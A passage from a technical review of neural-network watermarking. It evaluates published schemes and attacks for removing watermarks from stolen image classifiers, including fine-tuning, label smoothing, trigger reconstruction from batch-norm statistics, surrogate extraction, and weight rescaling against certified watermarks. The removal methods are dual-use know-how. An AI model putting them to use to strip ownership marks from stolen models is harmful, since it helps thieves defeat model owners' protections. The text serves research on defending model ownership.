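Every scheme failed against at least one attack. On CIFAR-10, removing a watermark lowered the accuracy of the thief's model by less than one point. On ImageNet, removing EWE lowered it by three points, and removing any other watermark lowered it by at most two.

No single attack removed every watermark. Lukas and colleagues write that transfer learning did so on CIFAR-10, but their own results show that DAWN survived it. Transfer learning followed by label smoothing, which trains the network on less certain labels, did remove every watermark on both datasets. The researchers spread 30% of each label evenly across all the classes, so on CIFAR-10 a label of 100% dog becomes 73% dog and 3% for each of the other nine classes.

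EWE survived ordinary retraining on both datasets but not transfer learning. Lukas and colleagues suggest that the watermark is in the simple visual features of the early layers, which a pre-trained network already has and doesn't relearn. This can't be the whole explanation, because retraining from scratch with a different architecture also removed EWE on CIFAR-10.

Knockoff Nets did much worse as a removal attack. On CIFAR-10, surrogates trained on the watermarked model's outputs for Open Images pictures kept almost all the watermarks. This fits the later EWE measurements, in which surrogates kept more of the watermark when the queries came from outside the task. On ImageNet, the attack never produced an accurate surrogate.

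### What the thief needed

On one graphics card, training an unmarked model took about an hour for CIFAR-10 and 100 hours for ImageNet. Transfer learning took about 40% of that time on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it took 23 hours, which cost $10 instead of $43 at the cloud prices Lukas and colleagues quote. Modification attacks were generally much faster, and on CIFAR-10 the fastest successful attack on abstract images took almost no time. EWE and the unrelated pictures took longest to remove on both datasets.

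Lukas and colleagues conclude that computing costs won't deter a thief. But $43 wouldn't deter anyone from training a model honestly either, so the main reason to steal one would be a lack of training data. The tests were generous with data, giving modification attackers a third of the training set and extraction attackers all of it, without the labels. When Lukas and colleagues gave attackers less data on CIFAR-10, retraining needed about 20,000 images to succeed and transfer learning about 5,000. On ImageNet, both needed at least 500,000.

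Whether a thief could collect that many depends on the task. Half a million everyday photographs are easy to find online, and the protected model can label them, but that many medical scans would be harder to find.

The thief's knowledge of the architecture matters less. Someone with a stolen copy of the model already has it. A thief training a surrogate can do without it and may even gain from using a different architecture, since the two most successful single surrogate attacks did so.

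### Thieves who know the scheme

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) gave the thief less data but, in some tests, more knowledge. They applied eleven schemes to each of five image datasets, producing 55 protected models. Lukas and colleagues also tested seven of these schemes. The thief had the stolen weights, half of the test images (5,000 for CIFAR-10), and images from another collection, labelled by the stolen copy.

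Besides six existing attacks, they built three for a thief who knows how the scheme makes triggers but has never seen the owner's. The thief trains an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input, to turn an image x into an image x′ while minimising

L = L_ae(x, x′) + λ · L_f(y_t, f(x′))

The first term keeps x′ similar to the kind of trigger the scheme uses. The second makes the stolen copy f put x′ in class y_t. Since the thief doesn't know the owner's secret class, they must repeat this for every class. The thief then gives each imitation trigger a random label other than y_t and adds the triggers to the training data for fine-tuning or for a surrogate, or uses them to choose what to prune.

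On CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning left 99% of the unrelated pictures working as triggers, while the better-informed attack, fine-tuning with imitation triggers, left 17%. The better-informed attack did worse than ordinary fine-tuning against text stamps on a traffic-sign model. It reduced their success rate only to 54%, because the autoencoder was bad at imitating text, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 0.4%.

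Lee and colleagues report that each scheme failed against at least five of the nine attacks. That count depends on their fixed threshold of 80%, below which they treat the owner's claim as lost. Ordinary fine-tuning broke 36 of the 55 models at this threshold, but would break only 19 at a threshold of 10%. On CIFAR-10, 24 of Adi and colleagues' 100 triggers still worked in a surrogate. Lee and colleagues count this attack as a success, but it would be a failure under the 15% threshold that Lukas and colleagues measured.

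The bar also produces some false successes. Lee and colleagues' EWE model for CIFAR-10 matched only 16% of its triggers before any attack. Pruning raised this to 18%, yet they recorded the watermark as broken. Of the seven models they recorded as broken by ordinary pruning, three were EWE models that started below 80%.

Their treatment of piracy is more convincing. They argue that a thief who adds a second watermark to a stolen copy gains little, because a judge can ask both parties for a working model without any watermark, and only the owner has one. (An owner who embeds the watermark from the first training step, as Li and colleagues do, would have to train an unmarked model specially.) The thief therefore has to remove the owner's watermark first. When Lee and colleagues trained surrogates and then added the thief's triggers, those triggers clearly outperformed the owner's in 24 of the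 55 models.

They also advise owners to give all triggers the same label, because two schemes that did so resisted ordinary fine-tuning best. A later attack, however, exploited the shared label.

### Removing a watermark without knowing the scheme

*Neural Dehydration* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs what the stolen network memorised and then trains the network to forget it. The thief doesn't need to know what the triggers look like. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which store the mean and variance of the activations they received in training. Owners usually train the network on its triggers repeatedly, so the triggers leave a trace in these statistics.

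For each class c, the thief starts with a batch B of 250 random images and adjusts them to minimise

Σ ℓ(f(x̂), c) + α · Σₗ ( ‖μₗ(B) − μₗ‖² + ‖σₗ²(B) − σₗ²‖² )

The first sum runs over the images x̂ and pushes them into class c. The second pulls the mean and variance of their activations at layer l towards the stored values μₗ and σₗ². Two smaller terms, omitted here, discourage extreme pixel values and jagged images. For EWE, the reconstructed images contained white patches like the real trigger.

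Forgetting all these images would damage the model, because they also contain features of ordinary pictures. Lu and colleagues therefore added two steps:

1. They check whether all the triggers share a label. A class that contains triggers as well as ordinary images is unusually varied, and the network's answers for it hold up better when the thief adds noise to the images and the weights. If one class stands out clearly, only its images need forgetting.
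2. They split each batch in half. The half that most strongly activates the neurons typical of its class counts as ordinary, and the other half stands in for the triggers.

The thief then fine-tunes the copy for ten epochs, giving the stand-ins wrong labels. If the triggers share a label, the ordinary half keeps its correct label and helps preserve accuracy, so the attack can run without any real images.

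Lu and colleagues tested ten schemes under three data budgets: 1,000 labelled images from the task, 2,000 unlabelled images from another dataset, or no data. The table shows seven of the schemes under the first budget, with the paper's rescaled scores converted back to the share of triggers that still worked. The exponential weighting scheme uses ordinary images with random wrong labels and transforms the network's weights while embedding them.

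| Watermark | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Triggers working (threshold) | CIFAR-100: accuracy | Triggers working (threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text stamp | 93.8% → 93.1% | 3% (10.4%) | 76.3% → 75.1% | 0% (2.4%) |
| Noise | 94.1% → 93.1% | 0% (47.0%) | 76.7% → 73.9% | 2% (1.5%) |
| Unrelated pictures | 93.7% → 92.7% | 0% (9.3%) | 75.9% → 73.1% | 9% (3.1%) |
| Li and colleagues' extreme pixels | 93.3% → 91.4% | 6% (19.7%) | 73.7% → 71.0% | 3% (16.7%) |
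| EWE | 94.0% → 93.3% | 0% (4.5%) | 67.7% → 67.1% | 0% (0.6%) |
| Abstract images | 93.9% → 86.0% | 13% (14.3%) | 75.6% → 64.8% | 22% (1.8%) |
| Exponential weighting | 92.9% → 88.2% | 7% (13.4%) | 76.0% → 62.8% | 20% (0.9%) |

On CIFAR-10, all ten watermarks fell below their thresholds. Lu and colleagues accept an attack if the copy keeps 90% of its original accuracy, which here allows a loss of more than nine points. Under the five-point rule, eight of the ten attacks would count as successes, and the abstract images would survive.

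The claim that the attack erases all ten watermarks holds only for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, only three fell below their thresholds, and on MNIST six did. Some of the others survived only narrowly. For example, 2% of the noise triggers still worked, just above the threshold of 1.5%. The abstract images did much better, with 22 of 100 triggers still working after an attack that lowered the stolen model's accuracy by 11 points.

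Even with no data, the attack removed the five CIFAR-10 watermarks that use a single label, for a loss of 3 to 5.5 points. An owner who follows Lee and colleagues' advice may therefore gain protection against fine-tuning but lose it against this attack. With 2,000 pictures from CIFAR-100, the thief brought nine of the ten watermarks below their thresholds, but 31% of the abstract images still worked.

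An owner can also misdirect the attack by adding 200 triggers that share one label to a set with varied labels. The attack then concentrates on the wrong class, and more than 90% of the original triggers survive, though the protected model loses about three points of accuracy. A thief could avoid this by always treating the labels as varied. When Lu and colleagues tried this on two single-label watermarks on CIFAR-10, the attack still removed them, and the model lost less than three additional points of accuracy.

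Extraction is hardly an alternative with so little data. A surrogate trained on 1,000 images was less than 50% accurate. In Lu and colleagues' tests, transfer learning with label smoothing reached only about 79% accuracy even with a third of the training set, compared with 93% or more for their own attack. Lu and colleagues say the combined attack originally worked with a third of the data, but Lukas and colleagues had given it the whole training set.

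Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEW*, designed a watermark against this kind of reconstruction. The owner trains the network to give the secret answer to a small patch of random pixels and the correct answer when the patch carries a little noise. A reconstructed trigger is rarely exact, so the real one should still work after the network is made to forget the reconstruction. After Lu and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10, 98.7% of the triggers still worked, compared with 2.7% without the noisy patches. In the same tests, exponential weighting kept 88.7% of its triggers, although Lu and colleagues had reduced it to about 7%. Two researchers worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the attack is unlikely to explain the difference. The papers used different networks, and the architecture may matter more than either paper suggests.

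### What a fair test has to include

Researchers should measure the threshold on unmarked models before running any attack, and publish the raw success rates from before and after each attack. Otherwise nobody can apply a stricter standard for false claims, or notice a watermark that was weak from the start.

The attacks should cover altered queries, altered weights, surrogates, and combinations of these. Xiao and colleagues, for example, extract surrogates and then run removal attacks on them, stating the number of queries and the share of task images available for removal. Qiu and colleagues leave extraction out, arguing that a thief with enough data for it would train a model honestly. That is reasonable for openly published weights, but it means their results apply only to stolen copies.

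A result also means little unless we know what resources the thief had. *ChainMarks* (2025) lists the access and data each attack requires, and *ComMark* (2025) tests surrogates trained with a different dataset, a different architecture, or both. The most useful comparison is still Aiken, Kim and Woo's, which uses a model trained on the thief's own data without the stolen model, provided that this model may start from the same public pre-trained network.

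Some of the simulated thieves should know the scheme, because insiders can leak it and researchers publish their methods. *ArmSSL* (2026) considers one thief who knows the trigger, another who knows the embedding procedure, and a third who knows everything. Both the schemes and the attacks also need careful tuning. Lee and colleagues broke several schemes with attacks that the original researchers had tried only with weaker settings.

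Testing on CIFAR-10 alone isn't enough, as the CIFAR-100 results for Lu and colleagues' attack show. Lukas and colleagues recommend including a task with large images and many classes, and checking the accuracy of each class separately. They found that embedding EWE or a stamped square could make a network forget one class entirely. With 1,000 classes, that lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points, which is easy to miss without per-class figures.

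## Protecting the watermark against changes to the weights

A removal test covers only the attacks that the testers tried, so a watermark that passes may fail against a new one. In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) tried to solve this problem with a proof. Their certificate guarantees that a stated share of the triggers will still work, however a thief alters the stolen weights, as long as the total change stays below a stated size. They measure the change as a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of every weight's squared change.

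### Testing noisy copies of the model

The method adapts randomised smoothing, which comes from research on adversarial examples. It adds random noise to an image many times and combines the classifier's answers, so that a small malicious change to the image has little effect on the result. Bansal and colleagues add the noise to the weights instead.

Let f(θ) be the watermark success rate of a model with weights θ. To verify the watermark, the owner or a judge makes many copies of the suspect model, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, and measures f for each copy. The median of these scores, h₅₀(θ), decides the claim. For any change δ shorter than ε,

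h₅₀(θ + δ) ≥ h_q(θ), with q = Φ(−ε/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and h_q(θ) is the score that a share q of the protected model's noisy copies do not exceed. The owner can calculate h_q(θ) before releasing the model.

Bansal and colleagues used σ = 1 and 10,000 noisy copies. For ε = 1, Φ(−1) is 0.159, so the owner sorts the copies' scores and takes roughly the 1,587th lowest, or one slightly lower to allow for sampling error. For a CIFAR-10 model with text triggers, that score was 51%, so no change to the weights shorter than 1 can push the median below 51%.

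A thief who changes the weights shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The median falls below 51% only if at least half of the shifted copies score below 51%. Only 16% of the original copies do. Even if all of those lie in the direction of the shift, a shift of one standard deviation raises their share to at most 50%.

The same reasoning gives the largest change that the watermark is certain to survive. If a share p of the noisy copies scores below the judge's threshold, the certified radius is

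R = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − p)

With σ = 1, the radius R is 1.28 if 1,000 of 10,000 copies fail and 0.52 if 3,000 fail. More noise increases the radius only if the triggers keep working under it, so the owner has to train the model to withstand the noise. For each batch of triggers, Bansal and colleagues raised the noise to its full level in 20 steps, drew 100 noisy versions of the weights at each step, and averaged the gradients.

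The table gives the share of triggers certain to work after a change of each length, with σ = 1.

| Task and trigger | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, text | 95% | 47% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, noise | 91% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, unrelated pictures | 94% | 45% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, text | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47% | 0% |
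| CIFAR-10, unrelated pictures | 100% | 100% | 97% | 35% | 0% |

The watermark lowered accuracy from 89.3% to 86.0% on CIFAR-10, and by about 1 point on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 points on MNIST. Raising σ to 1.2 increased the certified share at a distance of 1.2 from 5% to 74% but lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy further, to 84.2%. At σ = 1.5, training with the same settings failed.

### How far a thief moves the weights

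A certified radius of about 1 is small compared with how far fine-tuning can move the weights. When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 model at a learning rate of 0.0001, the weights moved 2.85 in the first epoch and 8.45 over ten epochs. At 0.001, they moved 19.9 and 45.7. The weights leave the certified region about a third of the way through the first epoch at the lower rate, and after about a twentieth of it at the higher rate.

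Bansal and colleagues nevertheless consider their radius substantial. They searched for the most damaging change of each length and found that a change of 0.6 could reduce accuracy to 80.5% and one of 1.8 could reduce it to 8.4%, which is no better than guessing. They conclude that certifying a radius above 1.8 would be meaningless. But a thief has no reason to move the weights in the most damaging direction. Fine-tuning moves them much further than 1.8, and in their tests it improved accuracy because the thief had new training data. A robust watermark must survive small changes, as they argue, but a certificate for small changes doesn't cover most of the models a thief would produce.

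The certificate's usefulness also depends on how distance is measured. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Dimension-independent Certified Neural Network Watermarks via Mollifier Smoothing*, argue that it becomes meaningless for large networks under measures that emphasize the largest single changes more than Euclidean distance does. ResNet-18, the network in these tests, has about 11 million weights, so changing each by just 0.0003 produces a Euclidean distance of about 1. Ren and colleagues replace the Gaussian noise with a different kind of smoothing to obtain certificates for such measures.

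### Attacks outside the certificate

Bansal and colleagues also ran attacks that went well beyond the certified radius. The thief had as much data as the owner and trained the stolen copy for 50 epochs, either on correct labels or on the protected model's answers. The table shows the success rate of text triggers on CIFAR-10. "Plain queries" sends triggers directly to the altered model, and "noisy test" takes the median over noisy copies of the model, which requires its weights.

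| Attack (learning rate) | Ordinary watermark, plain queries | Certified watermark, plain queries | Certified watermark, noisy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (0.0001) | 17% | 9% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning (0.001) | 14% | 11% | 100% |
| Training on hard labels (0.001) | 30% | 81% | 100% |
| Training on soft labels (0.001) | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Hard labels, with a penalty on large weights (0.1) | 8% | 27% | 0% |

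An owner who can only send queries gains no protection against fine-tuning. The noisy test does far better against fine-tuning, but its result is odd because the noisy copies recognise every trigger, while the original model recognises about one in ten. All the triggers share a label, so noise that pushes a network towards that class would also produce a perfect score. Bansal and colleagues assume without evidence that unmarked models score low on the noisy test.

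The penalty on large weights has the opposite effect and reduces the score on the noisy test to zero. Bansal and colleagues suggest that it moves the weights further. It also shrinks them while the test's noise stays the same size, so the noise becomes larger relative to the weights. A thief might achieve this without any training. In a network like ResNet-18, a normalisation layer follows each convolution and cancels its scale, so dividing the convolution's weights by 100 hardly changes the model's answers but makes the noise 100 times larger relative to those weights.

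Eleven further attacks, each limited to one hour, also affected the two tests differently, and none defeated both. Fine-tuning all layers reduced the success rate of plain queries to 15% in 99 seconds, but the success rate in the noisy test was still 96%. Resetting and retraining the last layer reduced the success rate in the noisy test to zero in 32 seconds, but every trigger still worked in plain queries. An owner who obtains the weights should therefore run both tests.

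*Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model. It adds more noise to the layers that fine-tuning changes most, and it runs the same test on an unmarked reference model, a control missing from the earlier work. The owner watermarks the model, without a special trigger, by training it so that a private classifier mislabels its pictures of, say, a cat. A trusted authority with access to the suspect model's weights then counts how often the classifier is wrong.

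After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on each of four image datasets, the test still detected the watermark at least 99.1% of the time, at a threshold set for one false claim in a million. Matching the noise to the layers raised the certified radius from 0.81 to 1.48 times the noise level. At a noise level of about 0.01, the larger radius is a distance of only about 0.015. With added noise, the test still detected the watermark 96.5% of the time against deliberate changes to the weights of length 0.8, whereas without the noise, detection fell to zero at a length of 0.2.

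### Why the certificate does not reach surrogates

A surrogate starts from new random weights, so nothing keeps its weights close to those of the protected model. In *Probabilistically Robust Watermarking of Neural Networks*, Pautov, Bogdanov and colleagues (2024) measured the distance for surrogates with the same ResNet-34 architecture as the original and found it was between 45 and 55 on CIFAR-10 and about 82 on CIFAR-100. If the thief chooses another architecture, the two models have different numbers of weights, so this distance is undefined.

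Distance in weight space is also a poor measure of how similarly two networks behave. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves every answer unchanged but can move the weights a long way. A surrogate can therefore closely copy the protected model's ordinary behaviour even when its weights are too far away for the certificate's guarantee about the triggers to apply. In Pautov and colleagues' tests, surrogates of the certified model matched only 3% to 8% of the triggers on CIFAR-10 and 2% to 4% on CIFAR-100. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not withstand this attack.

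The triggers can still carry over to surrogates by other means. Ngo and colleagues trained surrogates of a certified ResNet-18 on hard labels, and these matched 30.5% of triggers taken from photographs of house numbers. With a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the figure was 87.5%, compared with 27.5% for the same triggers embedded by Adi and colleagues' method. Text triggers hardly carried over in either case. The certificate can't explain these differences because it doesn't apply to any of the surrogates.

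### Training against the worst nearby change

Random noise rarely points in the direction that damages a watermark most. Qi and colleagues found that, for an existing watermark in an image generator, a random change to the weights had to be about 30 times as large as a carefully chosen one to damage the watermark noticeably. A model trained to withstand random noise may therefore still lose its watermark after a small, carefully chosen change.

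Gan, Li and colleagues found in *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability* (2023) that small changes to a protected model's weights can remove its watermark. They measured the size of each change relative to the length of the model's whole weight vector. Fine-tuning removed most of the watermark after moving the weights by 0.14. Moving them by 0.03 in the direction that most increased the error on the triggers reduced the watermark's success rate to nearly zero, while the model stayed accurate on ordinary images.

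Their remedy is to look for the worst neighbour during training and repair it. The owner solves

min over θ of [ L(θ, D_c) + α · max over δ of L(θ + δ, D_w) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε‖θ‖

L is the classification loss, D_c the ordinary data, D_w the trigger set, and α the weight of the watermark. The inner maximum is the neighbour that handles the triggers worst, and the outer minimum asks for weights whose worst neighbour still gives the secret answers. Finding the true maximum is infeasible, so Gan and colleagues take a single step of the full permitted length along the gradient g of the trigger loss:

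δ = ε‖θ‖ · g / ‖g‖

Each training step computes the gradient on ordinary images at θ and the gradient on triggers at θ + δ, then uses their weighted sum to update θ. On the CIFAR datasets, ε was 0.02, a change of 2% of the weights' total length.

At first this didn't work because of batch normalisation layers, which subtract a batch's average activation and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a trigger. In a batch of triggers that also average 5, the layer turns it into 0. In a batch of ordinary images with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, it becomes 2. The owner protected the watermark using statistics from triggers, but the thief fine-tunes the model using statistics from ordinary images. Gan and colleagues therefore normalise the triggers with the averages and standard deviations of an ordinary batch.

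The worst-neighbour search and the new normalisation help only when used together. In CIFAR-10 models trained on text triggers, the average share of triggers that survived across six removal attacks was 40% with ordinary training, 37% with the search alone, 17% with the normalisation alone, and 90% with both.

The thief in these tests had a fifth of the original training data and tried fine-tuning at a high initial learning rate of 0.05, fine-pruning, laundering, and three other methods for removing backdoors. The table gives the share of triggers that still worked afterward, measured with plain queries. "Noise training" is Bansal and colleagues' method for embedding the watermark.

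| Task and trigger | Ordinary training, average | Noise training, average | Gan and colleagues, average | Gan and colleagues, worst attack | Accuracy before attack, ordinary → Gan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, text | 40% | 31% | 90% | 69% | 93.9% → 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 14% | 2% | 54% | 3% | 93.6% → 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 24% | 8% | 94% | 87% | 93.5% → 93.3% |
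| CIFAR-100, text | 18% | 6% | 84% | 30% | 73.8% → 73.4% |
| CIFAR-100, noise | 40% | 21% | 60% | 1% | 74.1% → 73.0% |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 22% | 9% | 80% | 45% | 73.8% → 72.3% |
| ImageNet (100 classes), text | 20% | 5% | 60% | 21% | 74.8% → 72.3% |
| ImageNet (100 classes), noise | 10% | 7% | 34% | 1% | 74.5% → 71.5% |
| ImageNet (100 classes), house numbers | 49% | 30% | 93% | 82% | 74.7% → 73.6% |

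A thief will use the attack that works best, so the worst case matters more than the average. Noise triggers fail in the worst case on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, laundering removed them and left a model with 90.7% accuracy. House numbers, which share no common pattern for laundering to reconstruct, do much better. Even their 45% success rate on CIFAR-100 would be strong evidence if an unmarked model seldom put house numbers in the owner's class, but Gan and colleagues report no success rates for unmarked models.

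Training with random noise did worse than ordinary training in every row. This weakens Bansal and colleagues' suggestion that their training is worthwhile even without the certificate, but it does not contradict the certificate itself, which applies only to the noisy test and to small changes. Gan and colleagues point out that the earlier fine-tuning tests used low learning rates, as Adi and colleagues had done in 2018. When they fine-tuned a competing watermark called ROSE, it kept 77.5% of its triggers at a learning rate of 0.001 but only 10% at 0.02. Their own watermark kept more than 99% at both rates.

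Gan and colleagues' method does not certify that the watermark will survive, because a single gradient step can miss the nearby weights that damage it most. They also concede that limiting the size of the weight change is a simplification, since a real thief only has to keep the model accurate. Ngo and colleagues later fine-tuned models with five kinds of watermark, including this one, and found that none consistently kept the most triggers across trigger types, labels and learning rates.

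### Bringing a weakened watermark back

Ngo and colleagues asked whether an owner could recover a watermark after fine-tuning had damaged it. They retrained the suspect model on the owner's original training images, without any triggers. Training it on the triggers would prove nothing, because any model can learn them.

They explain the idea in terms of the loss landscape, where the height at each setting of the weights is the model's error. Training on ordinary images and triggers together takes the protected model to the bottom of a valley, where its error on both is low. Fine-tuning moves it away from there, though perhaps not out of the valley. Training on the original images may then lead it back down to roughly the same place, where the triggers work again.

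The experiments used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, with 200 triggers per model. The simulated thief fine-tuned each model for 50 epochs on data that the owner had not used, at a learning rate of 0.0001, 0.0005 or 0.001. The owner then retrained it for 30 epochs. How much of the watermark returned depended mainly on the trigger and on how far fine-tuning had moved the weights:

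- House numbers recovered most clearly. In ResNet-18 the success rate rose after fine-tuning at any of the three rates, but after the two higher rates it swung between low and high values from epoch to epoch.
- Noise triggers returned to as much as 100% after fine-tuning at the lowest rate. At higher rates there was no clear trend, especially in the transformer.
- Adversarial examples recovered after fine-tuning at the low and sometimes the middle rate.
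- Text triggers recovered least, and retraining sometimes made them worse. Ngo and colleagues suspect that these images have too much in common with ordinary ones, so that training on ordinary images interferes with them.

Gan and colleagues' watermark recovered in the transformer after fine-tuning at all three rates. Retraining did not restore it in the surrogate models, as one would expect if they had never been in the protected model's valley.

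Ngo and colleagues state that only a previously marked model improves under this treatment. The whole argument depends on this claim, but they report no figures for unmarked models retrained in the same way. Such a control is essential because the scores fluctuate between epochs. An owner who can stop at any epoch can pick the one with the highest score, and an unmarked model whose answers to house numbers also fluctuate might reach a high score at some point. A fair procedure would also fix the number of epochs in advance.

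The same idea might stop licensed customers from weakening the watermark. Ngo and colleagues added a batch of original training images after every two batches of the customer's data. In ResNet-18 this preserved more of the noise and house-number triggers, and it helped EWE with every type of trigger. In the transformer it didn't help, and some watermarks faded faster. The customer would also have to hold part of the owner's training data and return the model from time to time so that the owner could train the triggers in again. Paying customers might agree to these conditions, but the method wouldn't protect a stolen model because a thief wouldn't follow them.

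### Could an owner retrain a suspect's model?

Ngo and colleagues propose two ways. In one, the owner poses as a customer of the suspect's service, which lets customers fine-tune the model on their own data. The owner would then upload the original training set, with correct labels, to the suspect, which could harm the owner more than the theft did. The service also controls the learning rate and the number of epochs, and a thief can decline to offer fine-tuning.

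Alternatively, an impartial party retrains the model. This keeps the data away from the suspect and allows a proper comparison with unmarked models, but somebody has to compel the suspect to hand over the weights. An examiner who has the weights can also send the triggers to the model directly and run the noisy test. Retraining helps most when both of these give weak results, and it helps only if the thief fine-tuned the copy gently enough to leave it in the original valley of the loss surface.

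## Training a watermark to carry over into surrogate models

A surrogate starts from new weights, so an owner can influence it only through the protected model's answers. To make those answers carry the watermark, the owner can build triggers from the same kind of data as the queries. She can also simulate the theft by training a surrogate herself, then adjust the watermark until it carries over.

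### Triggers built from two ordinary classes

*MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024) combines images from two source classes and labels the result as a third class, as Wen and colleagues did. On CIFAR-10, for instance, it pastes part of an automobile picture into the right half of an airplane picture and labels it "bird". A thief who wants a working copy has to query the model with automobiles and airplanes, so the surrogate learns about both halves of every trigger.

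That can't be enough on its own, because a surrogate that knows both halves would sooner answer "automobile" or "airplane" than "bird". The training loss therefore also shapes the protected model's outputs:

L = α₁ · L_utility + α₂ · (β₁ · L_com + β₂ · L_ver) + α₃ · L_eva

L_utility is the loss on the ordinary task, and L_ver is small when the model labels the triggers "bird". L_com compares the output for a trigger w with the outputs for images a and b from the two source classes:

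L_com = KL(f(w), f(a)) + KL(f(w), f(b))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and grows as they become more different. L_eva applies to images that combine the same two classes in any other way, such as blending instead of pasting, and trains the model to give them one of their true labels. The model gave these other mixtures the secret answer 52% of the time without L_eva and 5% of the time with it.

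L_com and L_ver conflict, since a trigger can't have both the outputs of an airplane and the label of a bird. A standard algorithm adjusts the coefficients during training to find a compromise. In the finished model, the triggers' representations lie among those of real birds, about equally far from the automobiles and the airplanes. Lv and colleagues argue that a surrogate which learns to recognise birds from the model's answers will put the triggers in the same place. This isn't guaranteed, because the surrogate develops its own representations, but L_com clearly helps. Adding it to L_ver raised the share of triggers that worked from 81% to 100% in the protected model and from 27% to 76% in a surrogate.

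Across five tasks involving images, faces, news articles and spoken commands, an average of 83% of the triggers worked in surrogates trained on soft labels. The lowest figure was 59%, for a face recogniser with 1,283 people. When the thief used a different architecture on CIFAR-10, the average was 64%. All these figures exceed the 30% threshold that Lv and colleagues chose after testing false triggers on 200 unmarked and 200 watermarked models. The watermark did not carry over to surrogates trained on hard labels. Lv and colleagues explain that it depends on the exact position of the boundaries between classes, which hard labels reveal less precisely.

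Neural Cleanse flagged two classes in a CIFAR-10 surrogate, deer (anomaly index 2.9) and dog (2.2). Lv and colleagues count this as a failed detection because the secret class was bird. But a thief deciding whether to try a removal attack would take any flag as a warning. The WRK attack by Xiao and colleagues removes this watermark from surrogates.

### Wrong answers that carry the watermark

Mei and colleagues wanted to use the scheme as a baseline but gave up because the released code produced lower success rates than most of the published ones. The paper reports 84.4% for a small VGG-style network in one table and 71.05% for a ResNet-18 in another, which Mei and colleagues mistakenly criticize as different results under identical conditions. However, the paper's figures for the VGG-style network are inconsistent, with 84.4% in one test and 76.2% in several others.

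In 2024, Zhu, Liang and colleagues got the scheme to work in *Reliable Model Watermarking*. On CIFAR-10, 88% of the triggers worked in their surrogates, but the protected model was 85% accurate, compared with 93% and 94% for models with two other watermarks. It also misclassified 4.7% of its own training images, which a normally trained ResNet-18 learns almost perfectly. Their simulated thief queried the model with the 50,000 training images, so about 2,300 of the answers were wrong. When Zhu and colleagues removed the misclassified images and trained new surrogates on the rest, the triggers' success rate dropped from 88% to 30%, right at Lv and colleagues' threshold. The same filter reduced the rate for another scheme, margin-based watermarking, from 79% to 53%.

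Much of the watermark had therefore transferred through the protected model's mistakes. Zhu and colleagues call this the robustness pitfall and demonstrate it with a deliberately crude watermark. They take unaltered images of one class, label them as another, and train the model on them often. In the extreme case, the model mislabels the whole source class and surrogates copy the error almost perfectly. This lowers overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 by only about one point, which, as Lukas and colleagues had warned, is easy to miss without per-class figures.

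Paying customers also get the wrong answers that carry a watermark into a surrogate model. An owner might not mind using them otherwise, since a thief without true labels can't tell which answers are wrong. Customers also get a model that is easier to fool. Zhu and colleagues searched for a single change to at most 200 pixels, less than 0.5% of an ImageNette picture, that would make a model misclassify as many images as possible. Such a change worked on 2% of images for an unmarked model, 67% for MEA-Defender, 71% for Bansal and colleagues' certified watermark and 83% for EWE.

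### Rehearsing the theft

Tan, Zhong and colleagues (2023) developed SSW, a scheme that adjusts the triggers, in *Deep Neural Network Watermarking against Model Extraction Attack*. The owner trains a simulated surrogate alongside the protected model by repeating three steps. She alters the trigger images to make the simulated surrogate more likely to give the secret answers, trains the protected model on the new triggers, and then trains the simulated surrogate on the protected model's outputs. At the end, she keeps the triggers best suited to verification.

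The trigger images could change until any model gives the secret answer, which would produce false claims. To prevent this, SSW also tests the triggers on one or more independently trained models, which should not give the secret answer.

Mei and colleagues leave the triggers alone and adjust the protected model. Their scheme, T2S (short for "Tuning to Survive"), starts with a protected model that already has an ordinary watermark and a simulated surrogate that has none. Let θ_T be the protected model's weights and θ_S the surrogate's. The surrogate first takes one training step on ordinary images:

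θ_S′ = θ_S − λ · ∂L_KD(θ_T, θ_S) / ∂θ_S

L_KD is the KL divergence between the two models' answers, and λ is the learning rate. The owner then shows the triggers to the updated surrogate and computes L_WM(θ_S′), its classification loss on the secret labels. In a real theft she could not touch the surrogate's weights. But θ_S′ depends on θ_T, because the surrogate learned from the protected model's answers, so the chain rule gives

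∂L_WM/∂θ_T = (∂L_WM/∂θ_S′) · (∂θ_S′/∂θ_T)

With the old weights θ_S held fixed, only the second term of the training step depends on θ_T. Therefore

∂θ_S′/∂θ_T = −λ · ∂²L_KD / (∂θ_S ∂θ_T)

This second derivative describes how a small change in the protected model's weights would alter the direction in which training on ordinary queries moves the surrogate. The owner uses it to find weight changes that make this training move the surrogate towards the secret answers.

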